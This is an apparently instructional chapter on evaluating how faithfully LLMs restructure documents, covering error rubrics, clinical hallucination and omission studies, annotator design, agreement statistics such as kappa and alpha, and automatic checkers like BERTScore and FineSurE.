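The number of words a rewrite loses is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Devaraj and colleagues graded each error as 0 (no change or a trivial one), 1 (a real change that preserves the main idea) or 2 (a change that loses the main idea), with −1 for gibberish. A sentence about a musician's records lost eight words that named two songs, and they graded the deletion 1. A sentence about adding cover texts to a document lost only the four words "in the Modified Version", but they graded that deletion 2 because the permission now seemed to apply to the unmodified version as well.

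The term "main idea" works in a rubric for single sentences but not for documents. The clinic source, for example, makes three points (about the testing, the headaches and the approval), and none is obviously the main one.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify errors in medical notes by severity. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Their 18 experiments produced 450 notes from consultation transcripts, mostly by varying the prompts and workflows used with an old version of GPT-4.

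Doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. Then they went through the transcript and marked clinically relevant sentences as omissions if their content was missing from the note.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
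| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were much more likely to be major than omissions were. But omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for more than three times as many major errors. An error count or an average severity alone would not have shown both facts.

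They also divided the hallucinations into 82 fabrications, 56 negations of a clinically relevant fact, 33 cases where the model mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 unsupported claims about causes. Rewrite B would be a negation, the type that worried them most. Negations appeared mostly in the plan section of the note, which often contains instructions for patients or colleagues. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the baseline prompts, and newer models may have different error rates. Neither is a reason to doubt the design of the scheme.

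A rate also needs a unit, such as sentences or notes. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained a hallucination, but only 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different units may explain some of that range.

The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Asgari and colleagues estimate risk by combining five levels of harm with five levels of likelihood, as makers of medical devices do. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMECA to generated clinical text. FMECA is an engineering method that lists possible failures and ranks them by severity and likelihood.

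Most restructured documents don't need such a detailed analysis. A simpler test is whether an error could lead a reader who trusts the rewrite to make a different decision. Rubric writers have to specify who that reader is, because a missing month might matter to an auditor but not to a parent.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Many disagreements come from cases that the anchors don't mention, so a rubric needs a rule for each common one.

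In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), a model wrote that patients were stable when the doctors had mentioned only the patients' vital signs or appearance. It also named a brain disorder caused by liver disease when the callers had mentioned only an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis. The raters marked the inferences about stability as hallucinations because nobody on the call had said the patient was stable, but they didn't report those inferences as inaccurate.

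A workable rule is to accept what any careful reader would take from the source, including simple arithmetic, and to reject conclusions that need specialist knowledge. Under this rule, a rewrite of the clinic text may say that 5% of the patients reported headaches, because the natural reading is that the two patients were among the 40, although the source doesn't quite state this. Calling the headaches a side effect would be an addition, because the source doesn't give their cause.

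The same model sometimes wrote that a patient had received a drug when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. This error belongs with contradictions rather than inferences, as does turning "may" into "will", because both change what the source says.

Vendeville and colleagues distinguish a statement that contradicts the source from one that contradicts only general knowledge. Their example of the second is a claim that autonomous vehicles can fly, added to a sentence that doesn't mention flying. In restructuring, any addition is a fault, whether true or false, so the annotator can find additions without looking anything up. Whether an addition is true affects only how severe the fault is, and a false one will usually be worse.

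The model writes the headings, so they can contain errors too. For the line about headaches in rewrite A, "Complaints" is a safe heading, but "Side effects" would add a claim about what caused them. Annotators should also read each heading together with the text under it, because "Children are excluded" is too vague by itself but clear under "Drug approval".

**Moved content.** The professionals who simplified the Newsela stories sometimes moved information into a neighbouring sentence. Devaraj and colleagues compared one sentence at a time, so moved information could look like a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Restructuring a text moves much more information, so an annotator should search the entire rewrite before marking anything as missing. A change of order is an error only if the order carried meaning. In the study of doctors' calls, 2 of the 31 summaries listed events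 in the wrong sequence.

**Errors in the source.** Vendeville and colleagues assume that the source is entirely true, so annotators have no guidance when it contains an error. A rewrite that silently corrects the source still contradicts it. The annotator can note in a comment that the correction is right, but the score should stay the same. Otherwise the score would depend on whether the annotator happened to know the facts.

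### Scales, checklists, spans and claims

A rubric can record the same judgment in several formats. A scale is the quickest and suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how easy a structure is to follow. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored notes from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and other qualities. The model's notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and the physicians' notes averaged 4.90.

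That comparison is useful, but an average of 4.52 doesn't show what the model got wrong. Raters also tend to give scores near the top of a scale. Of the 150 correctness ratings for the model's notes, 137 were a 4 or a 5, and none was below 3.

With a yes/no checklist, annotators don't have to choose between neighbouring scores. Vendeville and colleagues had annotators check simplified scientific sentences for 14 types of error and collected 2,659 annotations. The annotators found no error in 31% of cases, lost content in 19.6%, out-of-scope text in 15.7% and a contradiction of the source in 13.5%. A "yes" doesn't record the number or severity of errors, so a sentence with one wrong number gets the same label as a sentence with four.

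A yes/no format does not make the definitions clear either. The guidelines use "Insects are vital for pollination" as an example of both overgeneralisation and lost content. The list of cases under "overspecification" repeats the list for overgeneralisation, its opposite, apparently by mistake. Annotators agreed on whether a sentence had an information error barely more often than chance, perhaps partly because the definitions were unclear. The best automated system in Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, had F1 scores of only 0.28 to 0.37 on the scheme's four groups of errors.

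When marking spans, the annotator highlights the exact words that are wrong. Anyone can then check the decision, and the evaluator can see where errors occur, as Asgari and colleagues did with the plan section. They marked whole sentences, and their software highlighted the closest matches in the other text. The annotator has to mark omissions in the source, since the rewrite has nothing to highlight. But matching passages between two texts takes time, and Vendeville and colleagues warn that it becomes harder with whole documents. Restructuring makes it harder still, because the matching passage could be anywhere.

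Claim-by-claim checking starts with a list of the source's claims. The clinic source has five:

1. The clinic tested patients.
2. There were 40 of them.
3. The tests took place in March.
4. Two patients reported headaches.
5. The drug was not approved for children.

The annotator looks in the rewrite for each claim on the list, then checks for claims that aren't on it. Rewrite A keeps all five. B keeps four and contradicts the fifth, C keeps four and omits one, and D keeps all five but adds one. This format is the slowest, but it doesn't depend on wording or order, and it catches the missing "not" because the annotator has to look for claim 5.

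The result depends on how the annotator splits the text. Rewrite C lost a third of the sentences but only a fifth of the claims. Annotators should therefore check every model's rewrite of a source against the same list, which one person can write and another can review.

For restructured documents, scoring claim by claim is the best way to assess content, and a short scale is enough for structure. Marking spans is a reasonable substitute when the rewrite stays close to the original order. A checklist works well as a first pass to find rewrites that need a closer look.

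### Scoring completeness and hallucination together

An empty page contains no false statements. If a rubric scores only hallucination, a model can improve its score by writing less.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured a similar effect in question answering. They inserted invented facts into long texts made from Balzac's novels and asked models 30 questions about each text. Some questions tested whether a model could find a stated fact, and others tested faithfulness, meaning whether it recognised when the text didn't contain the answer. One version of the prompt added a warning not to make anything up.

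At its maximum text length, ChatGPT-5-mini gave these results:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts found | 89% | 72% |
| Faithfulness | 73% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 81% | 81% |

The warning made the model refuse more often, including when the answer was in the text. Its faithfulness score rose sharply while its average score stayed the same, so either score alone would be misleading. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refuses every question would score 100% for faithfulness. The warning didn't affect every model this way, and Gemini-2.5-flash found nearly all the facts with or without it.

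The StruXGPT rubric gives an empty output 0 on all three scales, but it has no similar rule for a nearly empty one. A rewrite consisting only of "The clinic tested 40 patients in March" would get a 2 for completeness and a 5 for anti-hallucination, for a respectable-looking average of 3.5.

In the clinical study, scoring omissions and hallucinations separately made such trade-offs visible. One change to the prompt reduced both major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. Doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. Which is better depends on what was omitted and what was invented.

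An exact copy of the source omits nothing and adds nothing, so a perfect score on both doesn't prove that the model rewrote the text. Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026), in *TimpaTeks*, tested several methods of rewriting explanations for a five-year-old, a high-school student and an expert. The method with the highest average quality score from an LLM judge had copied the source in 43% of cases. When the judge ranked that method's three versions by difficulty, the average error was 0.92 places, about the same as random guessing (0.89). For versions produced with plain instructions to rewrite the text, the error was 0.08.

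So a rubric for restructuring also needs to score whether the text has been restructured. The StruXGPT rubric does this in a column mislabeled "factuality".

### A revised rubric

The following version fits on a page. It assumes that the task was to turn the clinic text into points with headings, and that the readers are parents and doctors.

1. List the claims in the source.
2. Search the whole rewrite for each claim. Mark it as kept, contradicted or missing.
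3. Read the rewrite again, including the headings. Mark any other claim that the source neither makes nor implies.
4. Call an error major if a parent or doctor who trusted the rewrite could make a different decision because of it. Otherwise call it minor.
5. Score the structure as good, flawed or absent.

The examples below serve as anchors:

| Error | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The clinic tested 40 patients in April." | "The drug was approved for children." |
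| Omission | The month is missing. | The headaches are missing. |
| Addition | "Parents should consult a doctor before use." | "The drug is safe for adults." |

A rewrite's structure is good if each heading fits the text under it and related points are grouped together. It is flawed if some headings are missing, repeated or too broad, and absent if none of its points have headings. Numbering counts only if the task required it.

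The table gives the results for the four rewrites, an empty page and an exact copy of the source. Scoring these last two as dummy texts before scoring the rewrites is an easy way to test any rubric.

| Text | Contradictions | Omissions, out of 5 | Additions | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | Good |
| B | 1 major | 0 | 0 | Absent |
| C | 0 | 1 major | 0 | Absent |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 minor | Absent |
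| Empty page | 0 | 5, some major | 0 | Absent |
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | Absent |

Adding the columns would hide the differences again. An evaluator who needs a single verdict can instead set a pass rule before scoring, such as requiring a good structure, no major errors and no contradictions of any kind. Only A passes under that rule. Without the structure requirement, D and the exact copy would pass too, and the evaluator would have to forbid minor additions as well to exclude D.

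A source of 2,000 words may contain hundreds of claims, too many to list for every document. The evaluator can instead choose a few paragraphs of each source at random and search the whole rewrite for their claims. The evaluator can then choose a few passages of the rewrite and search the whole source for support. Both searches are needed because the first finds omissions and the second finds additions.

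## Collecting and analysing human ratings

Rubric scores also depend on which texts the annotators read, what they know about those texts, and how researchers handle disagreements between annotators. Liu, Fu and colleagues hired 17 annotators through PAI-iTAG, an Alibaba Cloud labelling platform, and paid them 2,000 yuan in total to score the 1,000 rewrites. The paper includes the instructions and a screenshot of the labelling page, but it doesn't report annotator agreement, how many people scored each rewrite, how widely the scores varied, or whether annotators could see which model produced which text.

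### Choosing the sources

A purely random sample of a company's documents might contain 180 short emails and only two contracts, too few to judge. Sorting the documents by length and type and drawing a set number from each group is safer. The overall error rate then needs to be weighted by each group's share of the documents in real use. Suppose a sample has 100 news stories and 100 contracts, and 2% of the rewritten news stories and 10% of the rewritten contracts contain a serious error. The plain average is 6%, but if 90% of documents in real use are news stories and the rest are contracts, the expected rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

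The StruXGPT passages came from a pool of Wikipedia articles, medical questions and answers, financial opinions and model-written text. The paper reports one average for all 200, so readers can't tell whether the medical passages scored worse than the rest.

The way Liu, Fu and colleagues chose the passages may also have favoured Qwen-Max. They had it restructure about 30,000 passages, discarded the failures, which were mostly due to network trouble or output in the wrong format, and took the 200 test passages from the rest. Losing passages to network trouble does no harm, but the test also excludes every passage on which Qwen-Max had already produced the wrong format. They report that Qwen-Max produces the wrong format 7.4% of the time with the same number of examples in the prompt.

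Short sources take less time to check, so evaluators are often tempted to choose them. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) used only sources of up to 3,000 characters in their human evaluation to reduce the workload of the evaluator, who was one of the two authors. Such a limit is reasonable if the report states it, as theirs does, but the result doesn't apply to long documents.

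### Hiding which model wrote what

Annotators who know that a rewrite comes from a famous model may expect fewer errors and check less carefully. The evaluator should replace model names with codes and shuffle the rewrites. Layout can still reveal which model wrote a rewrite, as Qwen-7B's long "Note" would have done. The evaluator can show every rewrite in the same template when annotators score content, and show the original layout only when they score structure.

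Each annotator should also rate some rewrites from every model. If each of the 1,000 StruXGPT rewrites had one rating, each annotator scored about 59. An annotator who scored a full point lower than everyone else would lower a model's average by 0.29 if all 59 rewrites came from that model. If the 59 were spread evenly across the models, every model's average would fall by 0.06 and the ranking would not change.

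Having one annotator rate all five rewrites of a source saves reading time and keeps strictness constant. However, once annotators notice an omission in one rewrite, they can spot it more easily in the next. Showing the rewrites in random order spreads this effect across the models.

### Do annotators need to know the subject?

Liu, Fu and colleagues argue that their annotators needed no professional expertise because the task involved only linguistic and syntactic judgments. They are partly right, since a judge of faithfulness doesn't have to know whether the source is true. One of the two examples in their prompt describes how soaking rice absorbs water over time. It calls the relationship non-linear but gives the formula a*t + b = c, where a, b and c are constants. No non-linear relationship has that form, but a faithful rewrite has to keep the error. An annotator who only compared the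 two texts would rate such a rewrite correctly, whereas a mathematician might mark it down.

The argument is weaker when the rewrite changes technical wording. The other example in the prompt tells farmers to soak seeds in a disinfectant at "3000 times liquid". A model could reasonably rewrite this as "diluted 3,000 times", but an annotator who doesn't know the convention can't tell whether the model paraphrased the source or made something up.

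The StruXGPT output on Facebook's stock has a similar problem. The source argues that hype has inflated the price, but one of the trained models wrote that "the materiality of its assets is not justified". In accounting, materiality concerns whether information is important enough to affect investors' decisions, so the sentence doesn't paraphrase anything in the source. A reader who doesn't know the term could easily accept it as formal wording. By contrast, any careful reader can judge the other trained model's change from "most of their income" to "over 50%".

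The guidelines in *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of biomedical summaries, similarly reserve some errors for experts to judge, including wrong definitions, misleading background and synonyms that change the medical meaning. For restructured documents, it makes sense for trained non-experts to check every claim and pass any reworded technical term to someone who knows the field.

### Training, a pilot round and pay

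For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained annotators to record how 284 papers describe their human evaluations. Everyone first coded the same ten papers alone. The lead authors then went through the differences with each person and tightened any definition that had caused confusion, and everyone coded five more papers. This took three weeks. Later, a lead author rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

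For rewrites, the training texts should include answers and the reasons for them. Some should be faithful despite heavy rewording, like rewrite A, so that annotators also learn what not to mark as an error. The pilot then uses new texts, and its scores should be left out of the results because the rubric may change afterwards.

Human annotation can fail even after careful preparation. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. The researchers hired 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, to mark any words in a highlight that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. They ran three pilots, paid a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks, and spent almost £800. One check was a claim that a hotel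 in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the annotators passed.

Company experts then rechecked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that annotators marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged searching with Ctrl+F. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine longer inputs with potentially subjective judgments. Checking a restructured document of several pages is such a task.

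Pay also affects how carefully people read. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, warns that flat fees reward speed. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Liu, Fu and colleagues state that their payment was above the minimum wage but don't give the hours worked. At 20 yuan an hour, 2,000 yuan would buy 100 hours, or six minutes per rewrite if each was rated once and three minutes if each was rated twice. Even six minutes is a short time to compare a 2,000-token passage with a rewrite of nearly the same length and choose three scores.

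### Reading in both directions

Under the revised rubric, annotators first look for each of the source's claims in the rewrite, then check the rewrite's statements against the source. This order makes the second pass easier because annotators already know where everything is.

The hotel study suggests adding a "not found" label to the second pass. An annotator who searches for a statement and its likely synonyms but finds neither can use this label instead of marking an error, and a colleague can then look again.

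Raters should score content before style. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, asked people to rate texts that systems had written from small tables of facts. Raters scored omissions, additions, grammar and fluency separately, but their content scores tended to rise and fall with their language scores. A rule-based system with clumsy sentences did worse on content when people rated it than when language models did, and the researchers suspect that the clumsiness influenced the human raters. Headed points often read less smoothly than prose, so a text restructured into them could lose marks for completeness in the same way, even if it omits nothing.

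### Two raters and an adjudicator

Datasets with only one annotator per text may undercount errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators of medical text were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. The same pattern appeared in another medical dataset, where the missed errors included a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

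Adding raters helps only if the evaluator combines their marks sensibly. Suppose each rater finds 60% of the real errors, independently of the others:

| Rule for accepting an error | Share of real errors found |
|---|---|
| One rater marks it | 60% |
| Either of two raters marks it | 84% |
| At least two of three raters mark it | 65% |
| Any of three raters marks it | 94% |

A majority vote among three people is barely better than one person, because it throws out every error that only one of them noticed. Accepting every mark finds far more errors but also keeps all the false alarms. An adjudicator can remove the false alarms by checking each marked passage against the source, preferably without knowing how many raters marked it. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed explain how disagreements were settled, and majority vote was the most common method.

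The adjudicator's decisions should go in a separate column. If they overwrite the original ratings, nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each label 100 rewrites as clean or hallucinated:

| | Rater 2: clean | Rater 2: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: clean** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Rater 1: hallucinated** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

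Percent agreement is the share of rewrites with matching labels, which is (90 + 2) / 100 = 92%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each labelled 94% of the rewrites clean at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both raters would choose "clean" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and "hallucinated" with probability 0.06 × 0.06, so chance agreement is 0.8836 + 0.0036 = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the raters had agreed on 46 clean and 46 hallucinated rewrites and split the other eight evenly, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

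Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 0.08. The expected disagreement is the probability of drawing two different labels at random from the pool of all 200, of which 188 are clean and 12 hallucinated. This is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.113, so alpha is also 0.29. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha and kappa are only approximately equal (here alpha is 0.294 and kappa is 0.291), though James describes them as equivalent.

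Alpha suits a study like StruXGPT better because it works with any number of raters, even if each rates only some of the texts. It can also give larger disagreements more weight. On a scale from 0 to 5, researchers usually square the difference, so a 5 against a 3 counts as four times the disagreement of a 5 against a 4. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally.

Kappa and alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the texts get the same label. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), annotators judged whether pages were relevant to a query. Their alpha was 0.469, but Gwet's AC2, a related statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.760. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 on some tasks where one annotator gave every item the same label, although raw agreement and AC1, the version of Gwet's statistic for unordered categories, stayed high. The paper treats this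 as a known defect of kappa.

The defect is real, but kappa can also be low for a good reason. Suppose rater 2 stops reading and calls all 100 rewrites clean, while rater 1 still flags six:

| | Both raters read | Rater 2 calls everything clean |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | −0.03 |

Percent agreement and AC1 both rise when one rater stops trying to tell hallucinated rewrites from faithful ones. Kappa and alpha fall, as they should, because that rater's labels no longer help identify which rewrites are hallucinated.

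*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha so that readers can tell real inconsistency from the effect of lopsided labels. The table of counts is even more useful. In the original example, the raters flagged ten rewrites between them but agreed on only two of those, which is more useful for understanding the hallucination rate than the 92% raw agreement.

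Kappa also needs a confidence interval. With 100 rewrites and so few hallucinations, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, which ranges from no real agreement to quite good agreement.

Published agreement figures vary with the difficulty of the task. In *PlainQAFact* (2025), annotators decided whether each of 2,740 plain-language sentences simplified something in a medical abstract or introduced new content, with a kappa of 0.43. This task is close to deciding whether a sentence is an addition. Sedoc and colleagues trained their raters and dropped those whose average kappa fell below 0.5. Eighteen raters then scored the same 80 English texts, with an alpha of 0.64 for omissions and 0.67 for additions. However, their sources were tables of two to seven facts, which are far easier to check than a document, and dropping raters who disagree is bound to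 raise agreement.

High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right. For Spanish texts, the same study had alphas of 0.84 and 0.85, but the researchers mention that those raters might have used language models to produce their ratings. Shared instructions can also make raters agree without being right. If all 17 StruXGPT annotators had applied their anchors literally, they would have agreed on a high score for rewrite B.

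### How far marked errors overlap

Agreement is usually lower when annotators have to mark the exact words that are wrong. The usual measure is an F1 score that treats one person's marks as correct and scores the other's against them. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood calculated a lenient version, which counts any overlap between two marks as a match, and a strict version, which also requires the same type of error. Ranges in the table cover comparisons with two sets of human annotations.

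| Pair compared | Lenient, shorter texts | Lenient, longer texts | Strict, shorter texts | Strict, longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.19–0.20 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 0.27–0.29 | 0.19–0.26 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Gemma 3 and a person | 0.20–0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.04–0.07 |

The two annotators agreed surprisingly little. Even by the lenient measure, most of one annotator's marks did not match any of the other's. Agreement was slightly higher on the longer descriptions, where false alarms were more common, perhaps because both failed to find the same facts.

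The paper states that no model matched the human level, but this holds only for the longer descriptions. On the shorter ones, the annotations from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, overlapped with people's about as much as people's overlapped with each other. This was partly because GPT-4o marked far more errors, 298 compared with 144 and 161 in the two sets of human annotations. Both models are old, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The figures for agreement between people will stay useful for longer, because an automatic judge can't show close agreement with annotators who don't agree among themselves.

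### Averages and rare errors

Suppose two models each restructure 200 documents, and raters score each rewrite from 0 to 5. The first model gets 180 fives and 20 fours, and the second gets 196 fives and four zeros. Both average 4.9, but the second model has ruined four documents. The main result should therefore be the share of rewrites with at least one serious error, which is 0% for the first model and 2% for the second. Counting rewrites is better than counting errors, because a single rewrite with 15 errors would otherwise look like 15 failures.

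These percentages are uncertain too. Four bad rewrites out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if 1.5% of a model's rewrites contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after n rewrites without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, an evaluator would have to check 3,000 rewrites and find no errors. The median sample in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed was 170.

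Small differences between average scores can also be due to chance. The two StruXGPT models scored 4.41 and 4.37 for completeness, a gap of 0.04. Liu, Fu and colleagues don't report how much individual scores varied, but a standard deviation of 0.8 would be plausible on this scale. Each average over 200 rewrites would then have a standard error of 0.8 / √200 = 0.057, and the gap would have a standard error of √2 × 0.057 = 0.08, twice its size. The true difference could easily be zero or favour the other model. Under the same assumption, the gap of 0.49 between Qwen-Max and the untrained LLaMA2-7B is about six standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

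Before hiring raters, an evaluator can use a power analysis to estimate how many rewrites they need to score. With scores that vary this much, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.04 would require about 6,300 rewrites per model. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size.

Sedoc and colleagues had more data, with 1,080 English texts per system and at least two ratings of each text on a scale from 1 to 7. Their test separated systems that scored 5.57 and 5.43 on omissions, but not systems that scored 5.66 and 5.60 on additions.

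Using the same sources for every model makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult source is difficult for all of them. To compare two models on serious errors, the evaluator can set aside the sources where both models made one or neither did. Suppose 13 sources remain, and the first model made a serious error on 10 and the second on the other 3. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the first model is worse is suggestive but not strong.

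Rating each of 200 rewrites twice makes the scores more dependable, but the sample size is still 200. Treating it as 400 would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

### Would another team get the same result?

A second team could follow the same procedure and still get a different result. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, note that the cause may be ordinary variation in the texts or evaluators, or poor experimental practice. They recommend systematic reviews that combine comparable studies, but say that hardly any exist. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on the fifth round of an organised effort to repeat published evaluations.

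Most papers don't give enough detail for anyone to try repeating their human evaluation. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 pieces of information, such as the guidelines, the annotators' pay and the method of resolving disagreements, and gave credit for any mention. The median paper included seven. Only about half of those with several annotators reported how well they agreed, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals. The StruXGPT paper would do at least as well as the median, since it gives its scales, instructions, labelling page, platform, pay, number of annotators and number of texts. Most of what it leaves out is information a reader needs to judge how reliable the scores are.

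A standard form makes such gaps harder to overlook. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides one for a single experiment on a set of directly comparable systems, and a third version followed in 2025. Mei and colleagues also offer an example paragraph of about 150 words describing their own study. Such a summary can easily introduce errors. Theirs reports 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes/no questions, while their methods section reports 81% and 0.51.

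Publishing the individual ratings would protect against such slips. A file with one row per rating needs only the scores, any passages marked as wrong, and codes for the source, model and annotator. With such a file for StruXGPT, anyone could calculate annotator agreement and the spread of scores, compare the medical passages with the rest, and count how many rewrites scored 2 or less.

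## Checking rewrites with automatic judges

People can grade a few hundred rewrites, but an organisation that restructures thousands of documents needs a program to check most of them. Evaluators mainly use four kinds of program. BERTScore compares words, entailment models compare passages, claim-by-claim methods compare single statements, and LLM judges read both texts and apply a rubric. All four are meant to tolerate the paraphrasing that ROUGE-L penalises, but each misses different errors.

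### BERTScore

BERTScore takes two texts and returns recall, precision and F1, as ROUGE does. A language model first turns each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are, with 1 for the same direction. The program then finds the best partner for every word:

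recall = the average, over the source's words, of the highest cosine with any word of the rewrite

precision = the average, over the rewrite's words, of the highest cosine with any word of the source

A word's best match can be anywhere in the other text, so moving a section lowers the score only slightly. "Minors" can also match "children". Both properties suit restructured documents. But the score is an average over all the words, so one wrong word barely changes it. Suppose that in rewrite B of the clinic text, which lacks the "not", the 17 remaining words match at 0.98, and the closest match for the source's "not" is 0.70. Recall is (17 × 0.98 + 0.70) / 18 = 0.96, precision is 0.98 and F1 is 0.97, the same as its ROUGE-L score. These cosines are invented, but no realistic values would make the error stand out.

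BERTScore did worst of the eight general-purpose measures that Laban and colleagues compared on documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, probably because its underlying model accepts at most 512 tokens and so processed only the start of most documents. BERTScore ranked the five StruXGPT models almost as people did, but if Liu, Fu and colleagues used a model with the same limit, their scores also leave out most of each longer passage.

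### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. With the clinic source as the premise, the model should label "The drug was approved for children" a contradiction and "Parents should consult a doctor before use" neither. The labels therefore distinguish contradictions from additions. Some tools return only a single score from 0 to 1, which doesn't show whether a rewrite contradicts the source or adds to it.

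Input length is a problem here too. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) tested HHEM, a small entailment model with a limit of 512 tokens. By default, the software cuts long inputs from the end, where the hypothesis is, so it may remove the sentence being checked. Jing and colleagues divided the source into segments that overlapped by 32 tokens, scored the hypothesis against each, and kept the highest score. An older method, SummaC, similarly compares each summary sentence with individual source sentences, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores.

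Scoring each sentence against only its best-matching source segment fails when the support is spread out. If a rewrite merges a fact from the first page with one from the last, as often happens in restructuring, no single segment implies the merged sentence, and a faithful sentence gets a low score. SummaC's average, like BERTScore's, can also hide a single error, since 49 sentences at 1 and one at 0 give 0.98. A list of the lowest-scoring sentences is more useful than the mean.

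Empty phrases can also raise the score. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that two specialised checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, give higher scores to texts with added filler such as "the document discusses". The StruXGPT template opens every rewrite with "This passage talks about", so an evaluator should delete that phrase before scoring a rewrite with such a checker.

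### Claim-by-claim checking in both directions

Automatic judges need to check for the same two problems as human raters. To find hallucinations, they check whether the source supports each claim in the rewrite, and to find omissions, they check whether the rewrite includes each claim in the source.

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, automated both searches for summaries, with one prompt for each. The first prompt gives a language model the source and the summary. For every summary sentence, the model returns "no error", one of seven types of error or "other error", with a short reason. The second prompt gives it the summary and a list of key facts, short statements of what the summary should contain. For each key fact, the model answers yes or no and gives the numbers of the matching sentences. The scores are simple shares:

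faithfulness = sentences marked "no error" / all sentences in the summary

completeness = key facts matched by at least one sentence / all key facts

A third score, conciseness, is the share of sentences that match any key fact. In one example, a three-sentence summary of a travel story has one correct sentence and covers three of four key facts, so faithfulness is 33% and completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences match key facts, so conciseness is 67%. At least one of those two sentences contains an error, because a sentence can include a key fact and still get another detail wrong.

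In restructuring, every claim in the source is a key fact. With the five claims of the clinic source as the list, and a judge that makes no mistakes, the four rewrites score as follows:

| Rewrite | Failure | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3/3 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| B | Contradiction | 2/3 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |
| C | Omission | 2/2 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| D | Addition | 3/4 = 75% | 5/5 = 100% |

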